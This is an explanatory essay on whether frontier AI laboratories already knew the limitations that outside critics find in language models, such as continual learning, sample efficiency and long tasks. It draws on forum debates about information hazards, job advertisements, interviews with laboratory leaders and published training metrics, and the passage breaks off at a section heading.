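# Do AI laboratories already know the limitations that outside critics find in language models?

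## What is the dispute, and what does it mean for a laboratory to know a limitation?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable models, and people in the field call these companies frontier laboratories. Outside critics, meaning people who point out limitations but don't work at a frontier laboratory, say that the models need too much data, stop learning when training ends, become unreliable on long tasks, and are poor at finding a general rule in a few examples. The dispute is over whether people inside the laboratories knew about these limitations first, and whether an outsider's explanation of them is ever new.

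The answer matters most to people who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Suppose a researcher with this view thinks they know why language models still fall short of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do). Publishing the explanation would help other safety researchers judge how close the danger is and what kind of AI to prepare for, but it could also show anyone trying to build AGI what to fix. Writers on AI risk call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. The researcher is inclined not to publish, but a colleague argues that holding back is pointless because the laboratories already know about the limitation.

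If the colleague is right, the researcher's silence protects nobody and keeps information from people working on safety, but publishing might bring AGI closer if the colleague is wrong.

### "They already know"

In its strongest form, the colleague's reply is that the researcher should post the theory. On this view, the laboratories have billions of dollars and some of the best researchers in the world, and their unpublished work is well ahead of what the public can read, so they understand their models' weaknesses far better than any outsider does. Somebody inside has already thought of anything an outsider can think of, and has either tested it or has a whole team on it. The outsider's theory is probably wrong anyway, and hardly anyone will read it. Safety research also goes better when people talk openly.

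This is an extreme position, and some parts of it are stronger than others. The remark about being wrong and unread adds little support. Publishing a theory mostly does good when the theory is right and people take it up, which is also when it could speed up AI, so a low chance of this reduces the benefit and the harm together. The position depends mainly on the claim about the laboratories. If they already have the idea, they learn nothing from its publication, which still helps everyone else, though it might change which of many familiar ideas the laboratories focus on.

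Both sides of the dispute appear in a mid-2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the dangers of AI. In a post titled *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an author whom commenters call Val proposed that people who fear an AI catastrophe should reconsider their focus on doom if things in 2028 look much as they did in 2025. A commenter called Random Developer answered that language models alone would not quite reach AGI, but that a single clever insight would close at least half of the remaining distance. Random Developer thought the insight was probably a "recipe for ruin", which nobody could control once it was public, and that a weak AGI might run on a 2028 desktop computer.

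Random Developer would not say what the insight was, but gave some background. They said they worked with language models professionally and sometimes ran a quarter of a million requests a day. A year earlier, they had guessed that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away, most of them unknown, and one of those, models that reason through a problem in steps, had since arrived. They said they now had a specific idea, could sketch a research plan for it, and would have spent about $20,000 of their own money testing it if they had thought AGI was a good thing. They had written down detailed predictions and stored them safely. They also said that several research groups, at least one of them at a frontier laboratory, were working hard on the same idea.

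Another commenter found this way of talking unhealthy because others could not refute the idea while Random Developer kept it hidden. The commenter also doubted that explaining it in a forum comment would make any difference, since several frontier laboratories were already working on it.

The challenge is fair, but the evidence behind it is thin. The objector had never heard the idea. The thread's only evidence that any laboratory was working on it is Random Developer's word, and Random Developer vouched for only one. Val could not tell whether he was reading an honest report of a good theory or a notion that spreads because it frightens people, so he filed it under "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it. Random Developer was content with that, because they wanted to be credible enough to make a few clever people hesitate but not so specific that anyone would try the idea out.

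Some participants in the thread gave reasons to stay silent about a limitation even if the laboratories already know about it. One pointed out that a couple of laboratories reaching AGI internally is very different from anyone on the internet being able to reach it with a freely downloadable model. A further comment was about cost. Some improvements need ten times as much money at every step, so only giant companies can pay for them. Others are more like the step to reasoning models, where a university group could give an existing model a significant new ability for less than $5,000 of computing time. If the missing insight is that cheap to apply, the laboratories are only some of the people one would want to keep it from. The same commenter also thought delay was valuable in itself, and compared it to preferring to die of cancer in twelve months rather than six.

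### Why Steven Byrnes does not argue the point

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, explains his own reticence more fully. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their makers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, to become superintelligent instead. He states this as his belief and declines to defend it there.

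Byrnes's reasons for avoiding the topic depend partly on the audience. Some people want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and do not worry that it could kill everyone. He thinks language models are the wrong thing for them to work on, and he would like them to keep working on them. Other people do worry, and are preparing for the possibility that language models reach superintelligence. He does not want to dissuade them either, because he says he might be wrong and the group doing that preparation is already pitifully small. More generally, he regards the topic as an information hazard.

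For Byrnes, "the laboratories already know" would be a poor reason to speak up, because the laboratories are not the audience he fears most. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress toward AGI comes from researchers who experiment with small toy models and publish the results openly. He guesses that the new kind of AI could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build it. These are guesses, and he doesn't defend the one about hardware in that essay, but anyone who shares them will care less about what OpenAI knows than about what a graduate student might read.

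Writing in June 2025, Byrnes also responds to a claim similar to "they already know", that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that when a technology promises enormous profits, sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare. But they happen, and he cites wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. The long-standing million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has also not led to a proof. The argument he trusts most is based on the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It learns to do science and run companies, and nobody can yet say how it works, so he concludes that there must be important facts about learning that no one has discovered.

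The suitcases do not prove much, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage research. The cortex is better evidence, but it shows only that something remains to be found, not whether an outsider will find it before a laboratory does. In a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes still describes brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

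### How a language model learns, and when it stops

To follow what the critics say is missing, it helps to know roughly how these models come about.

Inside a model are a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start they are random and the model's output is gibberish. Engineers then feed it an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares this with the token that did come next. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the error is

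L(w) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where w stands for the weights and each p is the probability that the model, with those weights, gave to the token that really appeared. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the error. If it gave the right token only one chance in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight, which way to move it to make the error smaller, and moves it a tiny distance:

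w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step across trillions of tokens. In a shorter stage afterwards, engineers show the model examples of good answers. They also let it attempt problems, score the attempts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This scoring contributed a lot to the reasoning models that Random Developer counted as a breakthrough.

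Then the company normally freezes the weights and releases the model, and using the model does not change the weights after that. During a conversation, the model can also draw on its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents somebody has pasted in. If a user gives it an invented word and a definition, it will use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. It will not have the definition in the next conversation unless software saved a note and put it back into the window.

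One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* distinguished between two ways an AI could build up experience on the job: through changes to its weights, or through written material that it stores outside the model and reads again later. The commenter was waiting for weight changes, and called them a basic research puzzle that might take an unknown number of years. They wrote that if everyone was working on the problem and nothing had appeared by 2028, this would be a sign that it was hard, but they did not claim that all the laboratories were working on it.

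The four complaints have technical names. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example, and critics say language models gain far less than people do. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after the main training ends. A big obstacle to it is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal and staying accurate over a task of many steps. Researchers often track it with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Abstraction means finding a general rule in a few examples and applying it to an unfamiliar case.

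### Symptom, cause and remedy

People use the sentence "Models can't do continual learning" to make at least three claims. They may be describing a symptom, such as a model repeating on Tuesday a mistake that someone corrected on Monday. They may be naming a cause, either a shallow one (the weights did not change) or a deeper one (nobody has a dependable way to change them without damaging something else). They may also be proposing a remedy, some particular method of updating the weights that leaves old skills intact. For this dispute, a diagnosis means a symptom and a cause, and sometimes a remedy.

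Anyone who uses a model for a week can collect symptoms of its limitations. Causes are also easy to propose, but evidence for which one is correct is scarce because several can fit the same symptom. For example, a model that loses track of a long task halfway through might be unable to find the relevant passage in its context window, or it might find the passage but fail to detect that an earlier step went wrong. These two problems need different fixes. A working fix is even rarer than evidence of the cause, and is usually worth the most to a company.

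Byrnes's essay shows that a writer can say a lot about a limitation in public and still withhold the sensitive part. The symptom he gives is that no existing AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without any human help. The cause he gives, in very broad terms, is that language models are the wrong class of algorithm and lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He offers no remedy, and hopes that the people looking for one in the cortex keep failing until there is a much better plan for making such an AI safe. Random Developer withheld both the cause and the remedy.

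### Five things that "the laboratory knows" can mean

A laboratory is a few thousand people who do not all read each other's memos, so saying that it "knows" something is shorthand. It can stand for any of these:

1. Said: somebody who works there has stated the limitation, in a paper, a talk or an internal note.
2. Measured: somebody there has tested for it and can put a number on how often the model fails.
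3. Staffed: the company pays people to work on it.
4. Explained: researchers there understand the cause well enough to predict when the failure will appear and what would make it go away.
5. Fixed: a remedy works in a model that the company has released.

The steps get roughly harder as they go, but a laboratory can skip some. Engineers in this field often fix things they cannot explain. For example, batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network, spread because it improved training, and researchers later disputed the original explanation of why it did.

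An invented case shows how far apart the five can be. A laboratory sells a model that processes insurance claims. In January an engineer writes in a memo that the model keeps repeating mistakes that the claims staff have already corrected. In March a testing team corrects the model on 500 cases, opens a fresh session the next day and finds the same mistake in 310 of them. By June six researchers are working on the problem full time. They try the obvious approach, which is to retrain the weights every night on that day's corrections. Repeated mistakes drop to 90 in 500, but within a month the model's score on unrelated work falls from 91 to 84 per cent, and the researchers disagree about why. Some think the corrections overwrite weights that other skills depend on, and others think the nightly data is too narrow. In September the company releases its next version with frozen weights and a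 file of saved notes.

Suppose a laboratory has acknowledged that its language models do not learn from correction, measured the problem and assigned six researchers to it, but has neither explained nor fixed it. The researchers would learn nothing from an outsider's essay pointing out the limitation. An experiment showing which weights the corrections damage, and how to shield them, would give the researchers what they have spent months looking for. Yet in both cases, a forum commenter could truthfully have told the outsider beforehand that the laboratory was already working on the problem.

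The objection to Random Developer did not show that any laboratory had explained or fixed the limitation. "Several laboratories are working on it" means that they have assigned staff to it. Even the strongest version of the reply claims only a little more, that someone inside has had the thought and has either tested it or put a team on it. But a researcher who worries about an information hazard is usually withholding a cause or a remedy, rather than a symptom that every user can see. Reassuring them therefore takes evidence that the laboratory has the cause or the remedy.

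### What would count as evidence of priority

The most useful evidence is a text with a date that outsiders can check, so long as the texts on both sides make the same claim. A laboratory paper from 2020 that reports a symptom does not show that its authors knew the cause that an outsider proposed in 2024. Dates can also help outsiders. Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case: My Predictions Regarding AI Progress* on LessWrong on 5 March 2025, and could point to that date if a laboratory later presented one of the same predictions as its own. Random Developer's stored predictions are much weaker evidence, because nobody else can tell when a private file was written or whether its owner has edited it. People who want to keep their predictions private and still prove priority later can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about a long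 text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

Dates alone do not show who influenced whom. Two groups may make the same finding separately at about the same time, which historians of science call multiple discovery, or both may have taken it from an older academic paper. If a laboratory and an outsider reach the same diagnosis independently, that supports the "they already know" side even if the outsider was a few months earlier, because the laboratory would have found the limitation anyway. Independence is harder to establish when a text is popular. Ruthenis's post, for example, drew 155 comments, and people at laboratories may well have read it.

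A laboratory's surprise is the best evidence that an outsider contributed something new. Signs of surprise include staff having publicly predicted the opposite, a research plan that changes soon after the outsider's text appears, or a laboratory paper that credits the outsider. One surprised employee proves little, since a colleague may have expected the result. A later claim of "we knew that" also counts for little without a document to support it. Former employees can usefully describe what people inside believed at the time, though they too are speaking from memory unless they can date what they report.

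Because laboratories keep much of their work unpublished, a defender of the strong position can always suppose that an early document exists in private when none can be found. Outsiders cannot refute that, which is also why it deserves little credit. Released models are easier to judge. If a model still shows the failure, the laboratory had not fixed it in that model, whatever its staff had said, measured or understood, although it may have had a remedy that was too expensive or too risky to ship. A job advertisement is good evidence that a company is assigning people to a problem, but it is very little evidence about whether anyone there understands the cause.

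## What do job advertisements and public plans reveal?

Job advertisements are among the few public documents in which frontier laboratories describe problems they have not finished solving, because a company hiring a specialist has to say roughly what the work is. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic advertised for people to work on problems close to each of the critics' four complaints. The wording of the OpenAI and Anthropic advertisements below comes from the companies' own sites. Google DeepMind's is a little less certain because it comes from job boards, which republish employers' text.

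### Google DeepMind: memory, forgetting and the weights

The longest list of gaps is in Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Memory, Reasoning and Continual Learning, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement dated 25 June 2026 for a job in Toronto. The company wants someone to "mitigate catastrophic forgetting, and improve sample efficiency in non-stationary environments", which are settings that keep changing. The person hired would also design tests of complex planning, long-horizon memory and out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well a model handles cases unlike those it trained on.

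A critic could match all four complaints to what Google DeepMind is asking for, but two of the matches are loose. Critics who say that models need too much data usually mean the main training on trillions of tokens, whereas Google DeepMind wants quicker learning in a changing environment. Coping with unfamiliar cases is also broader than abstraction, because a model might handle some of them without finding a general rule.

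Google DeepMind lists several possible remedies for models' failure to learn on the job. They include work on attention over long contexts (how a model picks out what matters in a very long text) and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them into the context window. A model can use either while its weights stay frozen. The company also lists continual-learning architectures and "continuous training pipelines", which suggest weights that keep changing. A team that was sure of the cause would probably list fewer remedies, although employers also write broadly to attract more applicants.

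The preferred qualifications include knowledge of the overlap between machine learning and neurobiology or computational neuroscience. Byrnes hopes that people who look to the brain for better AI keep failing, but this frontier laboratory is at least willing to hire someone who knows both fields. The laboratory doesn't explain how it would use the neuroscience, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone there shares his diagnosis.

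Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Autonomous Agents* in London, which closed on 2 March 2026, is more specific about a remedy. Its topics include "the continual consolidation of experience into model parameters" (the weights). The company suggests reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and is used to build reasoning models, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs.

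Distillation could move knowledge from a model's context window into its weights. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software) might spend a day learning a company's booking system and fill its context window with notes. Engineers would then train a copy that cannot see the notes, adjusting its weights until it gives nearly the same probabilities as the version that can. If the training succeeds, the notes are no longer necessary. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases some of what the model had learned before.

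Even in this advertisement, Google DeepMind joins its topics with "and/or", so an applicant could work instead on fast adaptation while the model is in use, or on ways for a model to improve itself without degenerating. The company aimed the job at recent graduates, whose duties would include studying how existing methods fail, identifying the obstacles, and inventing ways around them. Google DeepMind was therefore hiring partly to diagnose the problems.

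A year earlier, the company had tried a different approach to unfamiliar cases, based on more varied practice and hardly at all on memory. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist / Engineer, Open-Ended Learning* (2025), from 22 July, expresses the hope that a learning process that endlessly produces new challenges for itself will yield strong out-of-distribution generalization.

The oldest of these advertisements gives the most support to the colleague who thinks the laboratories already know. Google DeepMind posted *Research Engineer, Continual Learning* (2024), for a job in New York, on 28 May 2024, about a year before the LessWrong thread in which a commenter was waiting for models that learn by changing their weights. A Google DeepMind advertisement with the same title placed the job in a Continual Learning Team, which would develop algorithms and infrastructure for large-scale continual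 learning. Keeping quiet in 2025 about the bare fact that models lack continual learning would not have hidden it from Google DeepMind, which already had a team for continual learning.

### OpenAI: more computing power for context

In *Agent Post-Training, Context Research*, a job advertisement that was online in October 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We believe that the final enabler for AGI is spending compute on context." Compute is computing power, and post-training is everything engineers do to a model after its main training on text. The person hired would run experiments on devoting more computing power to context, and the results would reach customers through a product called Codex Chronicle.

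The sentence most naturally means that models do too little with the information in front of them, and that more computing power would let them do enough. But OpenAI also calls this work "the next paradigm of model training", so some of the computing power may go into changing the weights. The sentence states what a recruiting team believes, and OpenAI gives no experiment to support it.

Other teams at OpenAI approach memory and long tasks differently. *Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a job in OpenAI's consumer devices group that was online in August 2026, describes AI systems that "learn over time" and adapt to the person using them. It mentions long-term memory, but most of the work is on reward models, which are programs that learn to score a model's behaviour as people would. Those scores guide further training. OpenAI wants them to reflect whether the person is better off over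 a longer period, as well as whether a single reply was good.

The same month, OpenAI was hiring for a team on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. In *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, OpenAI asks for evaluations of research judgment, of forming and testing hypotheses, and of carrying out long experiments. It also wants to train models to "develop missing capabilities". It doesn't list those capabilities, but since it wants to measure research judgment, it presumably doubts that its models have enough of it.

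Another OpenAI advertisement, *Researcher, Training*, is for the team that produces the language models. OpenAI wants new architectures that "improve model intelligence", and it mentions none of the four gaps. A gap's absence from an advertisement is poor evidence that the company has not noticed it, since the Context Research page shows that OpenAI had noticed these. The date of a saved copy is also a poor guide to when the company wrote the text. The Training page was still online on 27 November 2026, but much of it must be about two years old, because the "recent" models it mentions are GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released by the autumn of 2024.

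### Anthropic: practice on long tasks

Three Anthropic advertisements, all online in January 2026, focus on long tasks. In one, *Research Engineer, Universes*, the company offers between $500,000 and $850,000 a year to people who can build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and receives a score. Anthropic wants the environments to "go far beyond what models can do today", with ambiguous instructions, interruptions and interactions long enough that the model has to work to keep track of the context. The company evidently expects models to improve with realistic practice.

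Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Agent Skills* describes a team that works on planning, memory and reliable execution of longer tasks. The team gives the model extra training on the relevant skills, which changes its weights. It also builds tools around the model, such as a memory that the model can read and write, and context compression, which shortens old material so that the important parts still fit in the context window. Applicants must submit a project in which they got a language model to do something complex, and Anthropic invites them to describe the roadblocks they hit, which gives it a small number of outside observations about language models.

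Anthropic's advertisement *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* is for a job in a group that wants to build an AI scientist. The group sees long tasks as one obstacle and trains its models by having them operate computers.

The table compares the advertisements. The entries under "cause implied" are inferred from the work each job involves, because the employers don't explain why their models fail.

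| Advertisement | Gap named | Cause implied | Remedy bet on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Memory, Reasoning and Continual Learning, June 2026 | Forgetting, sample efficiency, long-horizon memory, unfamiliar cases | Current designs do not suit lasting memory or continuous training | Several: long context, retrieval, continual-learning architectures |
| Google DeepMind, Autonomous Agents, closed March 2026 | Learning from experience | What an agent learns in use does not reach its weights | Consolidation into the weights, and/or faster adaptation in use |
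| Google DeepMind, Open-Ended Learning, July 2025 | Unfamiliar cases | Training runs out of new challenges | Training that generates its own challenges |
| OpenAI, Context Research, online October 2026 | Making use of context | Too little computing power goes into context | More computing power for context |
| OpenAI, consumer devices, online August 2026 | Learning over time, long-term memory | Training rewards single replies too much | Reward models that reflect longer-term benefit |
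| OpenAI, recursive self-improvement, online August 2026 | Research judgment, long experiments | Models have had too little training on research work | Evaluations, training environments and data from real research |
| Anthropic, Universes, online January 2026 | Long tasks, keeping track of context | Training tasks are too short and tidy | Realistic training environments |
| Anthropic, Agent Skills, online January 2026 | Reliability on longer tasks, memory | Both the model's skills and its tools fall short | Extra training, memory tools, context compression |
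| Anthropic, Discovery Team, online January 2026 | Long tasks in science | Models use computers poorly | Practice at using computers |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Training, online November 2026 | None of the four | None | New architectures, for unstated reasons |

### Two laboratories, two remedies

OpenAI's Context Research post and Google DeepMind's Autonomous Agents post imply different answers to how a model should retain what it has been taught. OpenAI's post suggests that a model can learn a job from stored records if it uses its context window well enough. DeepMind's suggests consolidating lasting skills into the weights, because the records eventually become unwieldy.

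The two companies might agree on the cause and still choose different solutions. Stored notes are easy to inspect and delete, and they let a company serve every customer from one set of weights. Neither company has committed to only one solution, as Google DeepMind's "and/or" and OpenAI's consumer devices team show.

Still, the difference weakens the claim that the laboratories already know, because that claim assumes they agree, and these two are recruiting for different approaches. Suppose an outsider had good evidence that notes in a context window can never replace changes to the weights, however much computing power goes into reading them. The people at Google DeepMind who want to consolidate experience would welcome the support, but the evidence would be news to a team at OpenAI that believes context is the final enabler.

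### What the leaders say is missing

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, has publicly listed abilities that AI models lack several times. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one such list from a January interview, apparently from 2025. He named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. He added that the models were inconsistent, very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others.

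Hassabis gave a fuller list in January 2026, in an interview published by Kantrowitz (2026) as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windews, or better long-term reasoning and planning. He gave a similar list at a summit in New Delhi on 18 February. As an example of inconsistency, he said that a system can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone words the question in a certain way (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him on continual learning, saying that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

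Here the head of a frontier laboratory makes the same complaints as the critics about learning after training and about long tasks. He agrees with them less about data. When Kantrowitz asked about earlier doubts over progress, Hassabis saw some truth in the worry that data might run out, but thought there was more to get from existing data and designs. He was talking about the supply of text and did not say that models learn too little from each example.

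In a discussion of continual learning, the journalist Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that models have a "goldfish brain", since they can look things up but the underlying model doesn't change. Hassabis agreed that keeping a user's data in the context window was not enough. Ideally, he said, something would change the model itself over time, but "that technique has not been cracked yet". He offered "some clues", chiefly AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, but said it remained to be seen whether such methods would work in the messy real world.

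By his own account, the laboratory had stated the limitation and assigned people to work on it. It preferred one kind of remedy but didn't have one that worked. The exchange doesn't show that he knew of the limitation before outsiders did, because by January 2026 the symptom was familiar enough for a journalist to ask about it.

Yann Dubois, who works at OpenAI, apparently takes a similar view. The summary of his interview in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* lists continual learning among AI's biggest unsolved problems three years after ChatGPT. The wording is the publisher's, so it is weak evidence of what Dubois thinks.

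### A plan with a date

OpenAI's best-known public plan is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI reports that it has already met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result.

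The supporting data are more useful than the target because they include failures. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, yet very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. These figures show that OpenAI had measured where its models needed help, but not that it understood why they needed it.

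A target date also doesn't show that the company knows how to reach the target. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer who follows the gap between forecasts and practice, examines later internal figures from the company. In Naam's reading, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted.

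### How many people, how many chips, and does it work?

A job advertisement shows that a company wanted to hire at least one person, but not how many it hired, if any. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Science of Post-Training and Reinforcement Learning* comes unusually close to giving a headcount when it describes "a small team" that is just starting out. The team aims to build "a real science" of post-training for agents, which suggests that the people doing this training often lack a firm account of why their methods work. In March 2026 the company also advertised for someone to study the "frictions, and hard limits" on future paths of AI development, another job that consists of finding limitations (*Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, 2026).

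Computing power is even harder to trace. OpenAI published one breakdown in *Research acceleration*. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week the share of chips used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. The figures show how quickly a laboratory can reassign its chips, but not how many were being used to work on memory, forgetting or any other gap. The company writes that it balances openness against protecting proprietary information.

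It is easier to tell from public evidence that a laboratory has not solved a problem than that it has. Google DeepMind was hiring for continual learning in May 2024. Twenty months later its chief executive said that nobody had solved it, and five months after that the company was advertising again for someone to reduce catastrophic forgetting. The company may have learnt a great deal in between, but it had not fixed the problem to its own satisfaction.

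### What Google DeepMind keeps back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

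A six-month publication delay can reverse the apparent order of two discoveries. Suppose researchers at Google DeepMind finish a paper on 1 March and the company releases it on 1 September. An outsider who posts the same diagnosis on 1 June will appear to be three months ahead of the laboratory, despite being three months behind. Public dates can therefore show whether Google DeepMind or an outsider was first only when they are fairly far apart.

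Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts. Because a laboratory may withhold such work, the lack of a published paper on a limitation is weaker evidence that the laboratory didn't know about it than it would be at a university.

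This gives some support to the view that the laboratories know more than they publish. It doesn't show which limitations the unpublished work covers, or whether researchers found the causes of poor scores or only recorded the scores. The restrictions still allow some publication, since Google DeepMind's Toronto advertisement offers the successful applicant the chance to publish. A company that withholds its findings also keeps them from other laboratories, so one company can already know a diagnosis that is new to its competitor.

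### OpenAI opens one set of books

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that it had previously kept to itself. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text in a fixed sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, the prediction error from the formula for training, averaged over the tokens:

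log-perplexity = L(w) / n

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right token. That probability is 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the recent model.

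The improvement sped up in early 2026. OpenAI published scores for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the scores, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The score fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, had been looking for evidence on whether pretraining, the main training on text, had reached a plateau. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), he welcomed the figures as "great and rare transparency".

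For several years, OpenAI could see how slowly its pretraining was improving, while outsiders had to guess. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the bend in the curve matched what was already public: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw considered this the leading explanation, though not a certain one. If gw is right, some outsiders had correctly guessed that progress was slow without seeing OpenAI's numbers.

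OpenAI has not made public the methods it used to speed things up. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller degree to automation. Outsiders can also learn little from the scores about the critics' four complaints. A model's predictions can improve because it is larger, was trained on more text, or learned more from each example, and only the last would be progress on sample efficiency. Pachocki also points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what models can do but leaves the score unchanged.

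The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other laboratory has released figures comparable to OpenAI's, and that companies usually treat them as trade secrets. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated because publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but went ahead because he wants laboratories to agree on shared limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for publishing despite that disadvantage. If OpenAI had reason to hide even an average prediction error from Google and Anthropic, the frontier laboratories do not know everything about each other's progress.

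Pachocki also concedes, as Byrnes would recognise, that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". This could encourage an outsider, since he is chief scientist of a company with strong reasons to have found those insights already. But he expects machines to start finding them, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happened, an outsider who kept a simple insight secret in 2026 might delay its discovery by only a year or so.

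## Did the laboratories know that models need far more data than people?

The complaint that models need far more data than people was at least ten years old when Google DeepMind advertised in June 2026 for someone to improve sample efficiency. Outsiders made an early and precise version of it using DeepMind's own figures.

### Nine hundred hours of Frostbite

In 2015 DeepMind, which later became part of Google DeepMind, published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. It matched or beat a professional player on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes.

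In April 2016, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by four cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), compared the practice DQN and the professional had received. The professional had about two hours on each game. DQN had 200 million frames, or about 924 hours. That was nearly 500 times as much, and DQN also went back over each frame about eight more times. It still scored less than a tenth of what the professional did. Improved versions eventually reached 83 and 96 per cent of the human score, but slowly. One was barely better than random play after two hours and had reached 46 per cent after 231 hours.

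Two of the authors then tried the game after each watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes, each had played a game that beat the professional's average. The test was small and informal, but the difference is so large that a better test would hardly change the conclusion.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a person who sits down to Frostbite has spent years learning about objects, animals and other games, whereas DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. They thought people learn so quickly because they never start from scratch. They proposed that machines lacked several things they would need to learn this way, including a basic grasp of physics and of other minds, models of cause and effect, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts, and practice at learning itself.

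Only the cause and the remedy could have been news to DeepMind, since it had published both players' practice times itself.

### DeepMind's reply

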